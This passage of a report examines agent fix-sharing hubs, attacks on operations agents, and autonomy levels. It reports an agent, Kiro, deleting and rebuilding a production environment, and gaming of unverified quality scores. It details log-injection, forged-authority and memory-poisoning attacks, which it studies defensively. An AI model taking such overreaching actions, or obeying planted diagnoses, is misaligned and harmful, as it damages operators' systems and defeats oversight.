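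They then checked whether each Gene's validation commands tested anything:

| Validation commands in the Gene | Share of Genes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 66.0% |
| Only trivial commands | 18.2% |
| At least one legitimate command | 15.8% |

The researchers read a sample of 1,000 commands and wrote patterns to detect the trivial ones. Some printed "ok", some checked the installed version of Node.js (a program for running JavaScript), and some asserted that true is true. Genes with only trivial commands made up 16.0% of the total.

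The researchers ran the remaining commands in an isolated container that had Node.js but not the Capsule. The commands for another 2.2% of Genes passed even without the fix, so they can't have been testing it.

The 15.8% is an upper limit. A standard command such as "npm test" fails in an empty container because there is no project to test, regardless of what it would check in a real project. Ye and colleagues therefore treat failure in an empty container as a sign that the test depends on something missing, not as proof that the test is good.

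According to the study's abstract, over 84% of approved assets get past quality checks with vacuous tests. That figure is a share of Genes, not of approved assets, and it combines Genes that have no tests with Genes that have trivial ones. Missing tests and trivial tests need different remedies. A hub could use a single rule to reject Genes that have no tests, but many Gene authors might respond by adding a dummy command, which the hub could catch only by running it.

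Downloads and votes from other agents did little to make up for the missing tests. Agents had never selected and downloaded 98% of the assets, and 99% had received no votes. EvoMap still promoted about 75% of the assets, but would have promoted almost none if it had required confirmations first.

Of the Capsules that agents did call, 97% were reused. Ye and colleagues take reuse to mean that an agent successfully applied the Capsule to a local problem. But EvoMap's glossary defines its reuse count as first-time reuse by distinct agents, without mentioning success, so the 97% is weak evidence that the fixes worked.

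Popularity also depended on timing. Of the assets that agents had called, 92.8% were older than 90% of the others on the same topic, partly because older assets have had longer to collect calls. But calls also tended to concentrate on whichever asset agents picked first, so a better fix for the same failure could arrive later and never be tried.

EvoMap's payments encourage publishing over usefulness. An author earns 20 credits when the hub promotes an asset and 2 credits per call if the asset has a typical score of 21 to 40, so one promotion pays as much as ten calls. Most assets are never called. The most active 10% of agents published 82.1% of all promoted assets. One person in a user forum described running two AIs to farm credits, one to generate solutions and the other to review and publish them.

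Human review on this scale would be expensive. About 73% of the assets were less than 30 days old when the researchers collected them, which works out to roughly 19,000 new pairs of Genes and Capsules a day. At five minutes a pair, EvoMap would need about 200 reviewers working eight-hour days. A company whose agents submit a few fixes a day could easily afford a curator.

### Why the score depends on what authors report

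Differences in score, and therefore in ranking, came mainly from the intrinsic component because the other components varied little between assets. Usage was below 10 out of 100 for 99% of assets, so it added less than 3 points to their scores. Almost no assets had votes, and most were too recent to differ much in freshness.

Ye and colleagues checked the formula by fitting new weights to the scores they had collected. The fitted weight for the intrinsic component was 0.35, as published, and the weight for usage was 0.29. The weights for social and freshness were lower than published, but the data varied too little for these estimates to be precise. EvoMap therefore appears to use roughly the formula it describes. The intrinsic component dominates because the other components contain so little information.

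The intrinsic component is the average of six figures. The author enters five of them: confidence, success streak, size of the change, number of triggers and length of the summary. The sixth is the publisher's reputation, and none of the six requires the hub to run the fix.

The size of a change can be a misleading measure of its risk, even when reported honestly. EvoMap calls this size the "blast radius" and calculates it as files modified times lines modified, with smaller changes scoring higher. The pool fix changes one line in one file, so it would get almost full marks, yet that line could bring down Service B's database.

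#### An experiment with invented figures

To see how much authors could gain by adjusting these figures, Ye and colleagues registered new agents and published Capsules with chosen metadata, repeating each configuration 30 times. Each Capsule's text was a reworded abstract from an academic paper, so differences in score came from the metadata rather than the quality of a fix. Because authors can't delete assets from the hub, the researchers labelled theirs as tests.

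With median values the Capsules scored 38.6 on average, and with the best values 40.2. The researchers then set one item at a time to its worst value and kept the others at their best:

| Item | Best value | Worst value | Score with only this item at its worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of change | 1 file × 5 lines | 8 files × 300 lines | 36.0 |
| Triggers | 5 | 1 | 36.8 |
| Summary length | 200 characters | 50 characters | 37.2 |
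| Success streak | 10 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.10 | 37.8 |

The claimed size of the change mattered most, and the hub can't verify it because authors don't have to upload their full edit history.

Moving from median to best values raises a Capsule's score by only 1.6 points, from the 65th to the 75th percentile of promoted Capsules. A typical author might gain more, because the "median" configuration had a success streak of 323, while the study's appendix gives the median streak as 4. With a streak of 4 and the other median values unchanged, the score was 35.4, so the best values would add nearly five points.

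The difference between the worst and best values matters more for promotion. With all five items at their worst values, the average score was 23.9, just below the threshold of 25. The components other than intrinsic supplied about 17.5 points in every configuration, so a new asset needed only about 7.5 more to reach the threshold. An author whose accurate figures fell short could reach it by entering false ones.

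The Capsules in this experiment were reworded abstracts and did not repair anything. Ye and colleagues say they read the scores after promotion, which implies that the hub offered at least some of these Capsules to other agents as solutions.

The study provides less evidence that authors exploit the weakness in practice. Only six promoted Capsules had the best value for every item, and 1.4% had the best value for size of change. The hub's calculation is also not fully public. The published formula gives the best configuration an intrinsic score of about 91, but the hub scored it 65.

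### EvoMap's account of its safeguards

EvoMap advertises that "Every solution is validated before sharing", through automated testing, peer review and GDI scoring. Two thirds of the Genes had no validation commands, so this claim is hard to reconcile with the data unless a calculated score counts as validation. EvoMap's beginner's guide, *What is GEP?*, describes the intrinsic component of the GDI score as "code analysis, test coverage", but its page on promotion rules instead lists the metadata items that Ye and colleagues tested.

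The company has other safeguards. It rejects an asset that is at least 95% similar to another author's work, or at least 80% similar to the same author's. If the similarity is somewhat lower, it withholds the 20-credit reward. Authors with a poor recent record pay up to five times the normal publishing fee. Once an asset is public, users can vote it down or report it for manual review.

According to EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), the client program's documentation, every copy of Evolver connected to the hub also serves as an independent validator by default. It periodically collects a few assigned assets, reruns their validation commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and reports the results. The commands may use only three programs from the Node.js family, and each must finish within 180 seconds.

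Validators can catch an author who claims that a failing test passed. But they run the commands the author supplied, so they have nothing to run for a Gene without tests, and a command that only prints "ok" will pass on every machine. EvoMap also gives credits and reputation to validators who join the consensus, which could encourage them to agree rather than investigate. Ye and colleagues did not measure how well the validators perform.

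The documentation is more cautious about live systems than the marketing is. According to the documentation, users should treat Evolver as "not a live patcher", and a review mode waits for a person before applying a change. Assets that an operator imports with a separate script stay in a holding area until the operator marks them as validated. EvoMap does not appear to have replied publicly to the study.

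### Testing a fix independently

Independent testing requires a test the author did not write. The tester can build one from the record's symptom, evidence and preconditions, and use the author's commands as a supplement. If those fields are too vague to build a test from, the record is not ready for promotion.

Running strangers' commands is risky in itself. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting @evomap/evolver package, versions &lt;1.70.0-beta.5* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a compromised or intercepted hub response run malicious validation commands with the validator's privileges. EvoMap has fixed it, but testers should still use disposable machines that hold no passwords and cannot reach production.

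For the pool fix, the procedure has four steps:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** The tester starts two instances with 50 connections each and a database that accepts 500, then sends traffic until requests time out. The pools should be full and the database lightly loaded, as in the record. If the database is struggling, the tester has reproduced a different failure.

2. **Apply the fix.** The tester makes the exact change in the record and nothing else, raising the limit from 50 to 200. This also shows whether the instructions are complete enough for an agent that never saw the original incident.

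3. **Confirm recovery.** Under the same traffic, the timeouts should stop and the database should refuse no connections. The test has to hold the traffic at its peak for long enough to fill the larger pools if they are going to fill. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of judging the fix on a quiet evening.

4. **Confirm that the same test fails without the fix.** The tester puts the limit back to 50 and sends the same traffic again. The timeouts should return. If they don't, something other than the new limit ended them.

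The last step has to undo the fix and keep everything else the same. For example, changing a pool's limit often requires a restart, which can clear stuck connections by itself, so the tester should also restart the instances with the old limit. The empty container in the EvoMap study was a cruder version of this step because it removed the whole project along with the fix.

Some failures cannot be reproduced, such as an outage at an outside supplier or a fault that depends on rare timing. A store can keep fixes for these failures as advice for a person to read, but it has no test results to justify offering them for automatic use.

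Passing all four steps shows that the fix works on a system like A. To also test the precondition, the tester can repeat the third step with six instances and enough traffic to fill their pools. The database will start refusing connections, so the tester will find Service B's failure before B's agent sees the record.

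## Keeping forged failure reports and poisoned fixes out

The test with six instances catches honest mistakes because it relies on the author describing the failure and the change truthfully. An attacker can write a false description to pass the test. Some attackers bypass fix records and plant text in the logs, documents and tool results that agents also read, since outsiders can often write to those.

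### Who can write to what agents read

An operations agent can install software, change settings and run commands on production machines. An attacker who controls which fix it applies can use that access without breaking in. Other attackers want the agent to do nothing, for example to dismiss signs of an intrusion as routine traffic. A poisoned record in a shared store can cause either result long after the attacker has left.

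Attackers differ in how much access they start with:

| Who | What they can write | How it reaches an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who can use a public service | Web addresses, usernames and other input that the service logs | The agent reads the logs while it diagnoses a failure |
| Anyone whose documents or messages an agent reads | Instructions, code and accounts of past successes | The agent copies them into its memory |
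| Any registered contributor to the store | Fix records, confirmations and flags | Other agents retrieve the records and rely on their scores |
| Someone with access to the store itself | Any record, and the choice of which records to keep | Agents retrieve the records, which never went through the checks on submissions |

### False evidence in telemetry

When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, a web server usually logs the failed request, including the address the visitor typed, so outsiders can put their own text in the log. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025; USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that outsiders can use such entries to steer agents that run IT systems.

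The attacker in the study knows nothing about the agent or its model and can use only the public interface. An automated tool sends many faulty requests, each containing a short text that gives a plausible cause for the errors and a remedy. The errors accumulate until an alert starts the agent, which searches the logs, finds the attacker's diagnosis and adopts it. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests left the attacker's text in 29 telemetry entries.

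Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade a program to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. In about 90% of the trials, the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. A language model judged whether the remedies matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

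The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service. On the hotel service, outsiders could write only to the web addresses in traces, and encoding garbled their text. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and current ones may resist better. The applications also had no real fault during the trials, so there was no correct diagnosis to find instead of the false one.

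The attack works because the text offers the agent a plausible diagnosis, which is what it is looking for. Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections, which instruct a model to abandon its task and follow new orders. None succeeded, even in the setting where their own attack worked best, and the agent recognised the attack in just over half of the trials. The plausible diagnoses consistently got past three tools built to detect prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

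A human reviewer may not catch the false diagnosis either. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to its report. The reviewer would see this correct detail next to the attacker's conclusion.

#### Hiding a real attack

Attackers can also use log entries to make an agent overlook an attack. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied models that read logs for security teams. They generated logs of attacks, such as attempts to break into a database, and added text to the fields that an attacker controls. They then had GPT-4o-mini classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Each of the 48 test conditions included 120 malicious logs.

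Direct orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority often did. When the added text claimed to come from a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the malicious logs harmless. Summaries were even easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict distorted 96% of them, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. A monitor that checked only for an explicit "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of these distorted summaries.

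The model's recommendations were harder to manipulate, but with no defence, the two effective kinds of text led it to advise taking no action on 34% and 39% of real attacks.

Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification, but the actual rate was zero. An operator who tests only the well-known phrases will conclude that an agent is safe when it is open to forged authority and forged structure.

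### Separating evidence from outsiders' text

The simplest defence is to tell the model which parts of its input are data. Pandey and Bhujang put each log field between labelled tags and instructed the model to treat the contents as untrusted. This cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification from 68% to 15%. It did little to protect summaries, where forged-structure attacks still succeeded 75% of the time.

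They then tried adding either a filter for suspicious phrases or a requirement that the model choose among fixed answers. Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with tags and the filter, and 11.8% with tags and fixed answers. These averages are low partly because two of the four kinds of attack rarely worked even without a defence. With fixed answers, false-authority attacks succeeded in 33% of classifications, more than with tags alone, so a model limited to fixed answers can still be misled by what it reads.

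The study used one small model and synthetic logs, and its attacker never revised a text after seeing it fail. Its success rates cover only malicious logs, so they don't measure how many false alarms each defence would cause.

Pasquini and colleagues take a stricter approach and remove the outsiders' text. Their tool, AIOpsShield, relies on most telemetry having a fixed format. Before deployment, the defender sends the system faulty requests with a harmless marker in every field, then searches the telemetry for the marker. It appears in the places where an outsider could insert text. For each kind of entry, a language model then drafts a pattern to separate the text the system generates from the text an outsider supplies.

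AIOpsShield replaces the visitor's words with a label such as "username 12" before the agent sees the entry. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused forty errors. Engineers can still read the original log. In the pool example, the agent would still have everything it needs, because the service itself produces the counts of busy connections.

AIOpsShield needed 228 patterns for the three applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, and they report that it did not impair the agents' normal work on the benchmark. It would probably make some real failures harder to diagnose. For example, if one oddly formatted username caused a crash, the agent would see only a label in place of that username.

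The researchers repeated the same attacks and did not test the shield against an attacker who knew about it and looked for gaps. They argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the source code and find every field that outsiders can reach. Defenders keep that advantage only if they continue to check, since a new release may log a field that no pattern covers. The researchers also recommend checking the drafted patterns by hand and warn that some telemetry may have too little structure for any pattern to match.

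### False reports of success

Sanitised telemetry protects only the agents that use it. Another company's agent can read raw logs, accept an attacker's diagnosis and publish it as a fix record. That record has a genuine agent as its author, and agents that retrieve it never see the forged log entry it came from.

The attacker can also make the fix appear to work. Once the agent applies it, the attacker stops sending the requests that caused the errors. The telemetry then shows a recovery, and an honest agent reports a success.

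Attackers who have accounts can also falsify reports directly. If an attacker ran five agents and cq counted a confirmation from each, a poisoned fix's confidence would rise from 0.5 to the maximum of 1.0 without anyone having tried the fix. The same agents could lower the confidence of a correct rival fix by falsely flagging it. Any ranking that uses these scores becomes unreliable, as EvoMap's did when it used authors' own claims.

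The store needs two controls to keep out forged reports and poisoned fixes. Authenticated authorship ties every record, confirmation and flag to an account that the store can suspend, but on its own it does little against someone who opens five free accounts. The second control limits how far any one organisation can move a score. If each organisation's confirmations counted only once, five agents from the same organisation would raise a poisoned fix's score from 0.5 to 0.6.

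An attacker can respond to the cap by registering more organisations, so the cap is only as strong as the check on who counts as one. It also slows honest fixes, because a large company's many confirmations count as one. Nobody appears to have measured how well such a cap, or the similar weighting proposed for cq, withstands an attack.

### Planted successes

An attacker who can get text into an agent's memory can pose as the agent's own past. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false records of success in the memory of DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT that ran on GPT-4o. The attack has four steps:

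1. **Delivery.** The attacker puts a document where the agent will read it, such as the notes that accompany a software project. The document contains code, and the agent runs it.
2. **Storage.** The code builds a memory store of 110 records and saves it where later sessions will load it. A hundred records describe sound practice. The other ten recommend shortcuts such as skipping a data check or running a script from an unknown website, and carry tags that call them validated and safe.
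3. **Retrieval.** When a user later asks for an ordinary task, the agent searches the store in two ways. One search ranks records by the words they share with the request, and the other compares embeddings. Each returns its top three, and the agent receives every record that appears in either list.
4. **Imitation.** The agent treats what it has retrieved as examples of its own good work and copies them.

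Using two searches helps the attacker because a poisoned record needs to match in only one of them. The word search finds records that repeat the usual wording of a request, and the embedding search finds records that describe the same task in other words. The attacker therefore phrases the ten records as answers to common user questions.

Srivastava and He gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store.

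The study measured retrieval of the poisoned records. It did not measure harm, and it does not report how often the agent went on to copy a shortcut. The researchers wrote both the poisoned records and the 12 requests, and they did not run either search alone to see how much combining them added. The attack also depends on an agent that runs code it finds in documents, which an operator can forbid.

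#### Signing what the agent has done

Srivastava and He propose a provenance check as the main defence. After each task that passes its checks, the agent signs its record of the task with a private cryptographic key. At retrieval, the system verifies each signature and discards any record that lacks a valid one. An outsider who adds a record to the store can't sign it, so the agent never reads it.

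In a shared store, every agent would have its own key, and each operator would decide whose signatures to accept. The signature check would also remove useful unsigned material, such as old post-mortems, unless someone reviewed and signed it.

Srivastava and He suggest a second filter for cases where an attacker has stolen a key. It lowers a record's rank according to how likely the advice is to break a safety rule, and blocks the record if that likelihood exceeds a set threshold. They tested neither defence, so there are no figures for how many bad records either would stop or how many good ones it would reject.

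A signature proves who wrote a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the author was right. An agent that accepted a false diagnosis from its logs would sign the resulting fix in good faith, and the fix would pass every signature check.

### Harmful lessons from genuine successes

Attackers may be able to poison what agents learn using only genuine records. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that condense many successful runs into "skills", general instructions for later tasks. Every run the attacker supplies is genuine and has passed verification.

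The attacker chooses a behaviour that is right in some situations and wrong in others. They collect successful runs in which it was right, from several kinds of task, and attach notes that credit the success to that behaviour. Because the behaviour succeeds repeatedly in these runs, the system that writes the skill turns it into a rule without the conditions that made it right.

The pool fix could go wrong in the same way. An attacker could submit five true accounts of small services where a limit of 200 ended the timeouts. An agent summarising them might write "when the pool is full, raise the limit to 200" and leave out the number of instances. Each fix would still pass an independent test on the system it came from.

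Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash on two skill-writing systems and three kinds of task, using 15 genuine runs each time. The abstract gives a success rate of 95.71%, but that is the best of six results:

| Task | Success on AutoSkill (%) | Success on Trace2Skill (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 17.9 | 95.7 |
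| Writing data-analysis code | 30.6 | 36.6 |

The attack succeeded about a third of the time on the code-writing task, which is the closest to operations work. In the same experiments, an adapted version of MemoryGraft succeeded between 12% and 55% of the time. These figures measure wrong answers, so they fill part of the gap that the original MemoryGraft study left.

Openly malicious examples were much less effective. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues ran two earlier attacks a total of 36 times. The skill-writing systems rejected 24 attempts, kept only part of the harmful behaviour in nine, and kept all of it in three.

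One possible defence is for a store to discard contributors' notes explaining why a fix worked and keep only the evidence. On AutoSkill, the attack cut accuracy on the sentence task from 94% to 24%, but accuracy was 96% when the researchers removed the attacker's notes and left the runs unchanged. Removing the notes also restored accuracy on paraphrases, but on code it raised accuracy only from 44% to 45%, compared with 54% without an attack. The researchers removed the notes to see what made the attack work and did not test this as a defence, and the result for code suggests it would not be enough.

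#### Changing which true records the agent sees

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares false and true records directly. In its benchmark, an attacker can interfere with an agent's memory in five ways: writing a false lesson straight into memory, adding fabricated evidence, presenting true experiences without the context that limits them, choosing which true experiences the agent keeps, or changing the order in which the agent processes them.

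They tested six models on 1,016 cases in two formats, multiple choice and free answers. To make sure that memory caused any error, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly both with no memory and with clean memory. The share of those answers that the attacks changed, averaged over the five methods, ranged from 35.2% (Claude Sonnet 5, multiple choice) to 87.1% (Gemini 3.7 Flash, free answers).

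In the multiple-choice format, fabricated evidence changed 19.1% of Sonnet 5's answers, while a biased selection of genuine experiences changed 52.4%. Each of the five methods changed at least 71% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers.

The selection attack was also much weaker when the agent saw the whole pool of experiences instead of the biased selection. Sonnet 5 kept to the correct behaviour on 93.7% of questions, up from 47.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 96.2%, up from 28.8%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the larger pool gave the models more evidence of every kind, but it is still a good reason to keep reports of failure beside reports of success. If Service B's outage were on file next to the five small services, an agent summarising them would have a case that contradicted the general rule.

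Pan and colleagues assume the attacker can control what the memory system receives and, in some cases, what it keeps or in what order. They measured how models react to such interference, but not how often an attacker could achieve it in a deployed system.

### How well filters work

MemForm also tests five defences on DeepSeek V4 Flash. One filters the memory by keyword, one sanitises it, and one asks a language model to judge it. The fourth, Task Shield, is a published defence against prompt injection that checks that the agent stays aligned with its task. The fifth, A-MemGuard, is a published system built to protect agents' memory. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice answers that each attack changed. The last column shows the errors each defence introduced when the memory was clean.

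| Defence | False lesson | Fabricated evidence | Missing context | Biased selection | Changed order | Average | New errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Keyword filter | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Sanitising | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 55.2 | 58.5 | 0.0 |
| Model as judge | 30.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
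| Task Shield | 30.3 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 1.2 |
| A-MemGuard | 31.7 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 50.6 | 2.4 |

The keyword filter stopped no attacks, which makes sense because a true record contains no suspicious words. A-MemGuard achieved the largest average reduction in attack success, 8.2 percentage points, but nearly all of it came from attacks that targeted the order of experiences. None of the defences lowered the success of the other four attack methods by more than about seven points.

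Pan and colleagues built the cases without looking at how any model or defence responded, so the results cover only attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who tuned the records to get past a particular filter would probably do better. The set also contains no signatures, limits per contributor or independent tests of a fix, which are the controls a shared store is best placed to impose.

### What happens after poison enters memory

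*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single poisoned text through five widely used kinds of agent memory. The text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, while an agent handles office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The agent then continues with ordinary work, and the researchers record whether it stores the text, retrieves it later and acts on it.

They ran the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, first using a plain text. Then, to simulate an attacker who adapts, they gave a second model a description of the memory system and had it repeatedly rewrite the text using feedback from practice runs on a separate system. The percentages in the table come from 93 sequences of related tasks.

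| Memory system | Runs in which the agent stored the plain text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs with a later attack, plain text | Runs with a later attack, tuned text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 45.7 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 16.7 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 38.7 | 66.7 |

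Four of the systems stored the text almost every time. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because it extracts individual facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti usually stored the text but often failed to return it, because its search returns short statements about how things are related instead of the original passage. No system was immune, and the differences between them come from designs their makers chose for other reasons.

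Tuning helped the attacker most where the agent already retrieved the text but usually ignored it. When the agent using Letta retrieved the text, it acted on the plain version in 24% of tasks and the tuned version in 64%. The tuned texts also considerably affected three other models, although the attacker had tuned them only on Luna.

A full memory offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, the agent had many more records to draw on besides the poison. It then acted on the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never did with Letta. But with Memora, that low rate per task still led to at least one attack in 45% of runs. Likewise, if thousands of agents share a store, some will apply a poisoned fix even if agents seldom choose it.

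After acting on a poisoned memory, an agent also often copied the poisoned content into a new one, and later sessions retrieved the copies along with the original. Deleting the original entry would not remove the copies.

AIOpsShield and the five filters in MemForm were tested only against fixed attacks. MemoryDojo uses an attacker who adapts to the memory system, but it tests no defences. So none of these studies shows how a defence performs once an attacker has had time to study it.

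### Checks before promotion

It is safest to stop a poisoned fix before other agents can see it. A store can do this by filtering on provenance, rejecting a record because of where its contents came from, however convincing they are. For each piece of evidence, the submitting agent notes whether the system measured it or an outsider could have written it. The store then refuses any fix whose remedy names a software source, network address or version that appears only in text an outsider could have written.

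The genuine pool fix passes this check. Its evidence is counts from the pool and the database, and its remedy changes a setting that already exists in the service's configuration. An attacker could raise those counts by sending traffic but couldn't insert text into them. A version of the fix that sent database traffic to an attacker's "pooling server" would fail the check if the server's address had come from a log entry or a support ticket.

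Storing full logs with every record would be expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels, pointers to the full material, and hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the content. The accuracy of the labels still depends on the agent that submits them. A company can require its own agents to attach labels automatically, but a hostile contributor can label an invented measurement as real.

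Independent testing does not rely on the contributor's honesty. A forged diagnosis of the kind Pasquini and colleagues planted should fail early, because the attacker's requests caused the errors. Recreating the supposed cause produces no errors, and replaying the requests still produces them after the remedy is applied.

The tester should also cut the test machine off from outside networks and log every address the fix tries to reach. The fix would then fail because it couldn't reach the false pooling server, and the log would show the server's address. An attacker can also adapt to this by using software that behaves well until it detects a production system, so a fix that installs new software needs more scrutiny than one that changes a numeric setting.

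Some poisoned fixes will pass every functional test. A database with a known security hole can serve requests as well as a patched one, and a service can run normally with weaker encryption. To catch these fixes, the store has to check each change against a list of known vulnerabilities and a set of rules about what a shared fix may never do, such as add a software source or turn off a security check.

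## Deciding which fixes may run without human approval

Promotion makes a fix visible to other agents, but each system's operator still has to decide whether an agent that finds the fix may apply it straight away. The operator may decide differently for different fixes.

### Four levels of autonomy

Operators usually choose among four levels. The table applies them to the pool fix.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
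| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose only | Reports that the pools are full and the database is lightly loaded | Chooses a remedy and makes the change |
| Propose | Writes the new limit as a change to the configuration file | Reviews the change and puts it into effect |
| Act after approval | Prepares the change and waits | Says yes or no, after which the agent makes the change |
| Act and report | Raises the limit and describes what it did | Reads the report afterwards |

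Unlike an agent that only proposes fixes, an agent that applies them after approval needs an account that can change production, so the approval gate is all that stops it from acting early.

The level of autonomy should be set for each kind of fix on each kind of system, not for the agent as a whole. The same agent might restart a crashed instance without approval but wait for a person's approval before changing a database.

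### What companies say they allow

Several companies have described how they run such agents, and most keep them at the first two levels. All the figures here come from the companies themselves, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. After one alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to post a diagnosis, with the evidence and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer then decided what to do. The agent puts ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. It also drafts new playbooks, which engineers review.

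Reads make up 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, but that share is a poor measure of risk, because an agent could make a thousand harmless reads and then take down a service with one write. The agent's AWS accounts are read-only, which is a stronger protection.

At the data company Snowflake, an agent investigates failed data pipelines, tests a repair and opens a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if an engineer approves and merges it. Snowflake's *The Path to Autonomous Data Engineering* (2026) reports an average of under 16 minutes from detecting a failure to opening the request. Engineers merged hundreds of these requests in five months, but Snowflake does not say how many they rejected.

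*Stories from the Factory Floor* describes how LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software, splits the work among three agents. The first investigates an alert and, if it has at least medium confidence that the incident is real, writes a repair plan. The second rechecks the evidence and can rewrite the plan, or reject it and pass the problem to a person. The third makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

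GitHub's CI Doctor investigates failures in the automated tests and builds that run when programmers change their code. According to GitHub's *Meet the Workflows*, the team merged 9 of the 13 changes CI Doctor proposed (69%), including one that retries a request after a proxy refuses it. If CI Doctor had been allowed to apply changes without approval, the other four would have gone in too. The 69% comes from a small sample and doesn't measure accuracy, since a team can reject a correct change as unnecessary or merge a wrong one.

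The risk of misdiagnosis is a reason for caution. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on his experience as a reliability engineer at Anthropic. He rates models as superhuman at reading logs and traces, but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause. Suppose engineers had released a new version of Service A minutes before its traffic rose. An agent could easily blame the release and roll it back, which would leave the pools as full as before.

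Two vendors claim more autonomy for their agents. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, a co-founder of Komodor says that its agent solves "something like 30%" of cases alone and only informs a person. The article gives restarts, rollbacks and changes to a program's resources as examples of suitable work. In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), NeuBird's president claims that its agent can build and roll out a security patch within milliseconds to seconds, subject to customers' approvals and gates. Nobody can review a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed customers have to write their approval as a rule in advance. Neither vendor says how often its agent's unsupervised fixes go wrong.

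### The December 2025 interruption at AWS

Press reports have linked Kiro to an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which an agent had far more power than the one Somarouthu describes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times story. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

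Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

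The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe someone with more access than the job required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is a stronger control than an approval prompt inside the agent's own software because a user can switch the prompt off. For the pool fix, Service A's agent could have a read-only account, while a separate deployment program changes the limit and runs only with a recorded approval.

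Involving a person does not by itself make a change safe. In Amazon's retail incident of March 2026, an engineer followed the inaccurate advice from the outdated wiki. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that an Amazon executive then told staff to expect "controlled friction" in deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both statements can be true if the friction depends on how critical the system is, regardless of who or what wrote the change.

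### When waiting for a reviewer pays

The level for a fix should depend on its reversibility, its blast radius, its test record and the harm caused by waiting. An agent can set a connection limit back to 50 in seconds, but a deleted environment may take hours to rebuild. A wrong limit does more damage in a service that every customer uses. A fix is less likely to be wrong if it has passed independent tests on systems like the one it will change. Customers keep seeing errors while the agent waits for someone to wake up and approve the fix.

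An operator can put these facts into one comparison. Reviewing a fix pays when

**chance the fix is wrong × share of wrong fixes the reviewer catches × cost of a wrong fix > cost of waiting**

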